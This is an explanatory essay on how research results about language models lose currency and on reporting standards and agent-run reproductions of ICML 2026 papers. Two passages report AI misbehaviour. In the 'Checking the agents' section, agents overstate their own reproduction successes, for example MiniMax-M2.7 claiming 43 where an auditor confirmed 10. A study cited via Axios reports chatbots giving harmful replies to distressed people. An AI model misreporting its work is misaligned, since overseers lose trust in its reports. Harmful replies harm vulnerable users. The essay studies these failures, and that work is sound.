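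Scientists also move on from each model sooner than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used the model to produce a result. Use of a model typically rises, peaks and declines. Trišović defines its lifespan as the time that yearly use stays above half its peak. With each later year of release, models reached their peak 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have

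0.77³ ≈ 46%

of its lifespan. Models from 2019 peaked about four years after release, and models from 2022 after about two.

The estimates for the newest models are the weakest. Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly use and left out models whose use was still rising. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 has only three yearly figures, and a parabola can pass exactly through any three points. The drop in lifespan from four years to two between 2019 and 2022 is based on more data. A shorter lifespan gives other researchers less time to notice a mistake while they are using the model.

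### Marcus, Alexander and the next model

People argued about how long AI systems' failures would last long before anyone measured it. In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. Given a prompt about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been a fair test of whether a system could learn to understand language from huge amounts of text alone, that it had failed, and that researchers should consider different approaches.

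In 2022 Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on a later version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marks the answers. Alexander also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

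Alexander then gave the newer model six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in Marcus and Davis's August 2020 article, and scored it at 4.5 out of 6. One prompt was about a person who stirred lemonade with a cigarette. This time the model wrote that the ash made the lemonade bitter and the person poured it away, and it didn't mention a cremation association.

Alexander saw a cycle in which a critic finds tasks that a model fails and takes them as signs of something missing. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds harder ones. Alexander expected the cycle to continue and the failures of that time to disappear within a year or two, mostly because models would get bigger. But he wrote that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, because someone could fix every silly reply of ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, without making it intelligent.

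Alexander was right about the errors themselves. The newer model fixed most of them, and some systems now prove famous conjectures, which is much harder than counting trophies. Marcus's examples were a poor basis for predicting what the successors of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail to do.

Alexander's reruns can't show whether size was the reason, because a later version of a commercial model can differ from the earlier one in its training as well as its size. Current models also reason at length before answering and often use tools, so Marcus could fairly say that developers did add something to the approach GPT-2 represented. Some of the old failures may also have come from the prompts. When the newer GPT-3 said that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, Alexander asked instead what that person's first language most likely was, and it answered English.

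Alexander admitted to drawing on very few past cases. Queen and Zou's 50 findings are a broader test of the same expectation. It held for the 22 that expired, though not always within two years, and partly held for the 17 that weakened. It did not hold for the other 11, where better models haven't helped.

### When a newer version does worse

A newer model can also get things wrong that the older one got right, even if its average score rises. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query. They gave every version the same two prompts and compared each grade with a human one. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model work through a list of questions about the passage first.

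With the direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade for 55.8% of passages in one set and 60.3% in another. Its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it for only 35.6% and 38.7%. Yu and colleagues report that the newer model lost 28.0% of its predecessor's correct judgments, but it must have lost more than a third of them for accuracy to fall by 20 points. The figures are consistent if 28.0% is a share of all judgments, in which case GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

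With the list of questions, GPT-5 Mini lost only 11.5% and was more accurate overall than GPT-4o Mini, so it had not simply lost the ability to judge passages. With the direct prompt, the correlation between its grades and the human ones also fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 in the first set and from 0.55 to 0.54 in the second. GPT-5 Mini still put the passages in roughly the right order, but it gave many of them a different grade. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) drew the same distinction between behaviour and capability in the argument over whether GPT-4 had got worse. A new prompt might recover much of the loss.

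Losses also occurred where the newer version was clearly better on average. Google's Gemini Flash Lite became more accurate on both sets between versions 3.1 and 3.5, but with the direct prompt the newer version got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older one had got right. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released close together, the figure was 2.3%. These losses are unlikely to be due to chance, because Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and the accuracy hardly changed.

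They tested a single kind of task with two prompts, so other abilities may be more stable. But their results are enough to refute the assumption that a new model will do whatever its predecessor did reliably. If someone depends on an old result, it needs a retest, whether it was a success or a failure.

A result can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because people give it new material. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by the date of the text they were based on. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations when the scientific papers were newer, but better at answering questions about the news when the articles were newer. For 19 open-weight models on 12 sets of dated material, the most recent year's score predicted the next year's considerably better than the average of all earlier years did.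 Anyone who retests an old claim should therefore add some new questions to the original ones.

### Findings that last longer

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from *claim currency*, how far a conclusion is still supported after models and products have changed. Two conclusions from the same experiment can differ in claim currency. Iacono proposes asking which part of a conclusion depends on how close the tested system is to current ones, and sorts claims into four types.

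Claims about *current capability or rank*, such as an accuracy score or "AI cannot do this", can go out of date with a single new release. Claims about *the behaviour of a product*, such as what it refuses, how fast it is and what it costs, can change whenever the company alters the product, even if the model stays the same. Claims about *error patterns and their causes* vary in how long they last, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes but still make them in the same way. Claims about *people and institutions*, such as whether students trust a chatbot or how a hospital uses one, often change more slowly.

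This is one researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts which findings last. Queen and Zou's results fit the third type because some error patterns vanished, others faded and a few grew. Their results offer little evidence on the fourth type, since Queen and Zou tested models and not people.

A single study can contain several types of claim. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions research led from Brown University which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The models included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. A claim that a chatbot gives distressed people harmful replies is about behaviour, so it needs to be retested on the chatbots people use now. A better chatbot doesn't settle whether a profession's rules set out who is responsible for such replies, because that is a question about an institution.

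Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, suggests another sign that a finding may last. Reiter sees little point in knowing whether one obsolete model beat another, but thinks a problem shared by all the models in a study may be general and therefore worth knowing about. This is a good way to tell a widespread problem from one model's quirk, but a less reliable way to predict whether the problem will last. Even strong models once miscounted letters, for example, and newer ones seldom do. A problem that has persisted through several generations of models is more likely to persist in the next than one that affects every model of a single year.

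Problems with how people use models can also get worse while the models improve. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 citations invented by language models. The number had risen sharply as more researchers adopted the models, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the false references. How many get into print depends on how often models invent them, how many people use the models, which models they use, and whether anyone checks. The best models may since have brought the rate of invention close to zero, but authors and editors may still not be checking.

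### Deciding what to retest

Suppose a university department adopted this rule in 2023: "ChatGPT makes up more than half of its references, so students who use it will hand in false bibliographies. Nobody may use it to look for sources." To check whether the rule still makes sense now, the department doesn't have to repeat all of Walters and Wilder's study, because only some parts of the rule depend on current models.

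1. *Separate the claims.* The rule contains a measurement of GPT-3.5, an assumption that present chatbots are similar, an assumption that students don't check what they get, and a decision to ban the tool.

2. *Set aside what a new model can't change.* Walters and Wilder's figure for GPT-3.5 stands, whatever later models do.

3. *Look for existing retests of the claims that could have changed.* The assumption about present chatbots is a claim about current capability, so it comes first. Queen and Zou's retest is strong evidence that "more than half" is now badly wrong for leading models. It is weaker evidence about whichever free or older chatbot the students actually use.

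4. *Work out which result would change the decision.* If a bibliography has ten references and each has the same independent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false reference is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. That is nearly 100% when *p* is 55%, about 52% when it is 7%, and about 10% when it is 1%. A department that would lift the ban only if false references were rare has to know whether the rate is nearer 7% or 1%, so "much lower than in 2023" isn't precise enough.

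5. *Run a small test aimed at that difference.* The department should use the students' own chatbot with the settings they use. The original 42 topics allow a comparison with 2023, but they have been public for years and models may have seen them in training. It should therefore add new topics from its own field, including obscure ones, since invented facts in specialised subjects are among the problems that Queen and Zou found weakened but not gone. About 300 references from many separate conversations, without a single false one, would suggest a rate below 1%.

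6. *Check for a problem that the old test would miss.* On Zyskind's evidence, the likelier fault is now a real paper that doesn't say what the chatbot claims. Someone should read a sample of the cited papers and compare them with the chatbot's description. This may take longer than looking up all 300 titles.

7. *Test claims about people on people.* A better chatbot can't show whether students check their sources. For that, the department needs recent student work, or a survey if it trusts the answers.

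If the test in step 5 goes well, the department should drop the 55% figure and the ban that depended on it. It would still have good reason to make students open every paper they cite, though the main purpose would have changed since 2023, from checking that the paper exists to checking what it says.

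## Reporting a result so that it can be judged after the model is gone

A university department can still use Walters and Wilder's 2023 study because they published their prompts, the models' texts and the rule for counting a citation as real. If they had published only "ChatGPT makes up more than half of its citations", nobody could now tell which model they meant or repeat the count. Most results about language models come with much less detail, partly because researchers accept many kinds of evidence that don't require it.

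### What researchers accept as evidence

Machine learning researchers usually publish their main peer-reviewed papers at conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS instead of waiting for a journal. They also cite benchmark scores, preprints, companies' launch reports and public demonstrations. A reader can check different things in each of these sources.

| Form of evidence | What a reader can check | What the reader usually has to trust |
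|---|---|---|
| Score on a shared benchmark | The questions and scoring rule, if they are public, and how other models do on the same test | That the model had not seen the answers, and that the harness was fair |
| Preprint | The method, plus any code and data the authors released | That somebody other than the authors has read it critically |
| Company report | Whether the released model does as well, once there is one | Tests on private versions, and the company's choice of what to leave out |
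| Peer-reviewed paper | The same as for a preprint | That the reviewers were competent, and that the code gives the published numbers |
| Public demonstration | That the system did the task once, if the whole output is public | How many attempts failed first, and how much people helped |

Benchmarks have had the most influence on the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987 a test by the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI systems for transcribing speech did no better than simple statistical methods. This result contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network easily won the ImageNet image classification contest, and interest returned.

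Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta's introduction to an interview with him, Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

A flawed test can still put models in the right order. In Walters and Wilder's study, the share of false citations depends heavily on how strictly one counts mistakes, but GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 under both the stricter and the looser count. Someone choosing between the two models needs only the order, while a teacher who wants to know how many false references to expect needs the share itself.

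Rankings can also depend on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in one harness and loses to it in the other, so even a paper that reports only a ranking has to describe its harness.

Peer review checks less than many readers assume, because reviewers seldom run the code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues report in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that major machine learning conferences have authors fill in a reproducibility checklist, but reviewers rarely verify the answers. They built an AI agent, AuditOwl, that compares a paper's claims with its code, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 87 had released code, but only eight had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced.

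AuditOwl also reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of them and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, though it doesn't show how many real problems AuditOwl missed.

### Rerunning a whole conference

Two projects in the summer of 2026 used AI agents to rerun the experiments in papers from that year's ICML. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran its agents on all 168 papers that the conference selected for oral presentation, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the agents read each paper, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each of the paper's claims.

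Only 104 of the papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in just eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share with over 80% confirmed is therefore 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on which total is used.

How SAI treated unfinished experiments makes a much bigger difference. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims confirmed, but 42% to 50% when SAI left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Many of the unconfirmed claims are therefore untested rather than refuted. 程 nevertheless opens by saying that 58 of the 92 papers cannot be reproduced, when these are the papers in which SAI confirmed 40% of the claims or fewer.

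The usual causes of failure were code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken links to other software, and results that differed from the paper's. Only a small share, four papers, relied on models that their providers had already withdrawn. But the papers studied were new, and more of the models they used will be retired in the next few years.

SAI's most convincing findings are contradictions between a paper and its own files. They are stronger evidence than a missing file, which only leaves a result unproven. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of scores from a grading model that appeared nowhere in its code.

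Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, ran the other, much larger project with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints. From 15 July to 2 August, volunteers used their own coding agents to try to reproduce any ICML paper they chose, and an automated judge checked the results, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Each attempt produced a public logbook, with a page for each main claim that recorded the commands and output. Participants also had to publish their scripts and intermediate files, so other people can look for mistakes in a reproduction without repeating it.

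Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

These percentages are easy to misread because the average paper had 16 claims. Suppose that agents tested all 16 and wrongly rejected just 1.6% of sound claims. Even if every paper were entirely correct, the share with at least one "falsified" claim would be

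1 − 0.984^16 ≈ 23%

The true error rate is unknown, but some of the problems were certainly real, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in its mathematics. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But reviewers later showed that some of the falsifications were wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A paper in the 23% needs a closer look, but it would be unfair to call it refuted on this evidence alone.

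Money also limited what the volunteers could test. Hugging Face gave $20 worth of computing to each of the first 750 who joined and asked for it. SAI estimated that rerunning one oral paper in full would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices. Seventeen of the 105 would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Many volunteers therefore ran smaller versions of the experiments, which is one reason so many claims remained undecided.

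Under Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* guide, agents had to label reduced experiments as "toy", but they could replace a closed model with a similar open one if the model wasn't the paper's own contribution. They had to record the swap, but they didn't have to label the experiment "toy" because of it. This is sensible for a method that is supposed to work with any model, but it also means that a claim measured on GPT-4o could count as verified without anyone running GPT-4o. Readers who care about the original model have to check the logbook to see which one the agent used.

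### Checking the agents

An agent's own verdict is not enough to establish that it succeeded. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested four agents on 100 machine learning papers each, asking them to recover a particular number from each paper. The agents claimed 128 successes in the 400 attempts, but a separate auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 overcounted its successes, claiming 43 when the auditor confirmed ten, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time, so better agents may reproduce more papers and judge their own work more accurately.

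The same test gives some idea of how much released code helps. When the authors had released no code, 13 of 132 attempts (10%) succeeded, compared with 60 of 268 (22%) when there was code to start from. The papers in the two groups also differed in other ways, so the code may not explain the whole gap.

People still seem to be needed. In the social sciences, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-led teams were worse at assessing reproducibility than people with AI help, who did no better than people without it. But people can't check papers on this scale. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for reproducibility work that is now an official track at NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year.

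### What the proposed standards ask for

Authors can save later checkers much of this trouble by reporting more at the start. Several groups have proposed what to report, and their proposals differ mainly in how many stages of producing and later checking a result they cover.

Michaelov and colleagues ask for the least. They say that authors who use a closed model should report its version as precisely as they can and the dates of the runs. Later readers can then tell when they should definitely not expect the same behaviour, though Michaelov and colleagues don't think these details make the result repeatable. Authors who use an open-weight model should say when and where they downloaded it, describe the software and hardware, publish their code and, if the licence allows, keep a copy of the model.

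Their accompanying checklist is meant for readers and reviewers as well as authors. It doesn't replace their more basic question of whether a closed model can support the kind of claim a paper makes.

VERSIO-AI, the 13-item list that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, concentrates on the model version and on elicitation, which includes settings such as reasoning modes, tools, the software around the model, temperature and prompts. Authors often leave these settings out. Gringras and Salahshoor examined papers on models that can reason before answering, and only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. Leaving out the settings can mislead readers more than leaving out the exact model version, as GPT-6 Astra's widely varying scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

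Gringras and Salahshoor wrote the list for the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing model on a practical task. The list can stand alone or supplement a longer medical guideline. They acknowledge that a checklist can only assess what researchers disclose, and can't show whether an unreported setting would have changed the result.

TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is one of those longer guidelines, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It belongs to a family of guidelines for clinical prediction models, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of a disease. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, neither it nor the related guidelines for clinical trials and diagnostic tests fit the simpler studies that VERSIO-AI is for.

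Iacono adds what should happen after the test. The six practices are:

1. Say which kind of claim the paper makes, such as a dated observation, a current ranking, or a finding about people that should outlast one model.
2. Publish "Model Facts", which cover the exact version, how the authors reached it, the dates, the hidden instructions, the settings and tools, the number of repetitions, any grading model and, where relevant, the cost.
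3. When the journal accepts the paper, list the important models released since the test and say which conclusions they might affect.
4. If a central claim is both important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance and try them on a successor.
5. Leave the original analysis as it was and publish any update as a dated addition, including one that weakens the conclusion.
6. Decide what will trigger the next review, and write "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z", not "language models achieve Z".

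Only the second practice and the wording in the sixth overlap much with the other lists. Iacono also admits that nobody has tested whether the small set in the fourth practice predicts the result of a full rerun.

Iacono suggests including difficult cases and important failures in that set, but a set made up only of the old model's failures can hardly show anything except improvement. The imaginary model from earlier always gets 10 of 30 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on the rest, so it fails about 15 in one run. If a tester gives the same model those 15 again, it will get 2.5 right on average, and its score will seem to have risen from 0% to 17%. Such a set would also miss anything the old model could do and the new one can't. The set should therefore include some of the old model's successes, and the tester should also rerun the old model on it if that model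 is still available.

Iacono wrote the paper with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT and filled in the Model Facts for that work. The entries give the product name and a two-day period, but Iacono could not see the exact version, hidden instructions or default settings, and did not log the cost. Someone who tests a chatbot through its website will often have to write "unknown" in the same places. Writing it is still useful because readers then know that the missing details were never available.

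Most of this reporting is voluntary. VERSIO-AI is a candidate that its authors opened to public comment for 60 days, and Iacono's practices and Michaelov and colleagues' checklist are proposals. TRIPOD-LLM is an established guideline, but authors have to follow it only if a journal asks them to. Michaelov and colleagues know of only one conference or journal policy on closed models. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language technology conferences, tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. That protects authors who can't or won't use such models, but it doesn't require authors who do use them to report anything. Gringras and Salahshoor want editors and reviewers to enforce disclosure. They also want funders to make it a condition of grants and to provide access to the models.

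### Rewriting "ChatGPT scored 68%"

If an abstract includes the sentence "ChatGPT scored 68%", readers first need to find out whether the testers used ChatGPT itself. Researchers often write "ChatGPT" when they sent their questions to a model through the API, without the website's hidden instructions and tools. Testers who did use the website should say so, give the model name it displayed, and state that they couldn't see which snapshot it was using.

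In the version below, the testers used the API. The model names are real, but the test and its results are invented.

*From 9 to 13 September 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o (snapshot of 6 August 2024) correctly answered an average of 68.0% of 200 four-option pharmacology questions over five runs, which ranged from 66.5% to 69.5%. We sent each question through the API in a new conversation, at temperature 1, with no system instructions, tools or web search. We counted refusals as wrong. The questions, prompts, scoring code and all 1,000 answers are in a public archive. The result applies to this snapshot and set-up. When the journal accepted this paper on 2 June 2025, OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 and o3, which we did not test. We plan no further tests.*

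From 14 January 2027 nobody will be able to repeat this test in the ordinary way, because OpenAI is shutting GPT-4o down. Readers will still be able to check the testers' scoring against the saved answers. If 30 of the 1,000 answers were refusals, a reader who thinks refusals shouldn't count can divide the 680 correct answers by 970 and get 70.1%. A reader who suspects that the scoring code rejected correct answers because of their formatting can read the rejected answers.

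The five runs are close together, so chance within the model matters little here. The choice of questions matters more. With 200 questions and a score of 68%, the standard deviation from that source is at most

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 200) ≈ 3.3 points

A different 200 questions of the same kind could plausibly have given a score anywhere from about 61% to 75%. A reader can calculate this range only because the paper gives the number of questions.

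An abstract can include the sentence "GPT-4o scored 68% on 200 pharmacology questions in September 2024", which is only a few words longer than the original and would prevent most of the misreadings. The other details won't fit there and can go in the methods section.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Reporting an experiment in full is much cheaper than rerunning it, though some researchers will object that they don't have the time or money. The large sums in SAI's estimates are for rerunning experiments. The testers in the example already know the snapshot, dates and settings, and 1,000 short answers take up less storage than a photograph. Full reporting is harder when answers contain patients' records, which somebody has to anonymise, or when publishing the questions would let future models train on them. In those cases the testers could keep the full files private and let a few outsiders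 examine them.

A list with 50 subitems also takes time to fill in, and authors may tick boxes carelessly if nobody checks. A journal that wants to start small should ask for the snapshot, the dates, the settings and the saved outputs. Authors can't collect outputs from a model after it is retired, though they can still explain their reasoning if a reader asks.

Retesting every paper after every release would leave researchers little time for anything else, and Iacono agrees that it would be costly and often unnecessary. A dated statement doesn't need retesting, because it will still be true in 2030 that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024. Retesting matters when somebody wants to rely on the result now, and that person may be better placed to do it than the original authors. Queen and Zou could retest 50 findings, most of them by other people, because the set-ups were available. A hospital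 that bases its rules on a score should decide in advance when it will retest and who will pay.

The hardest question is whether to give up peer review for speed. After reading the 2026 journal paper that had tested GPT-4o, Turner advised researchers to post preprints before review, and perhaps to skip review if their results would be out of date by the time the first comments came back. The ICML reruns seem to support this, since papers that had passed review often lacked working code. But neither project reran papers that reviewers had rejected or never seen, so we can't tell from these results whether unreviewed work is much worse or no worse.

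Rerunning a test also can't replace criticism of its design. Anyone who repeated the 2023 study of GPT-4 and prime numbers on the same two snapshots would probably have got the same sharp drop in accuracy. Matching results would not have exposed the flaw that Narayanan and Kapoor noticed, which was that the test used only primes.

The preprint let them find the fault within days, while both versions of GPT-4 were still running, and the authors had time to improve the test before the journal published it. Iacono similarly recommends publishing the measurements first in a dated preprint, then putting the design and interpretation through a slower journal review. But most preprints get far less attention than a paper about GPT-4 getting worse. For an obscure one, the journal's reviewers may be the only people who look for such a mistake, so skipping review to save a few months is unwise if doctors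 or officials will act on the result.
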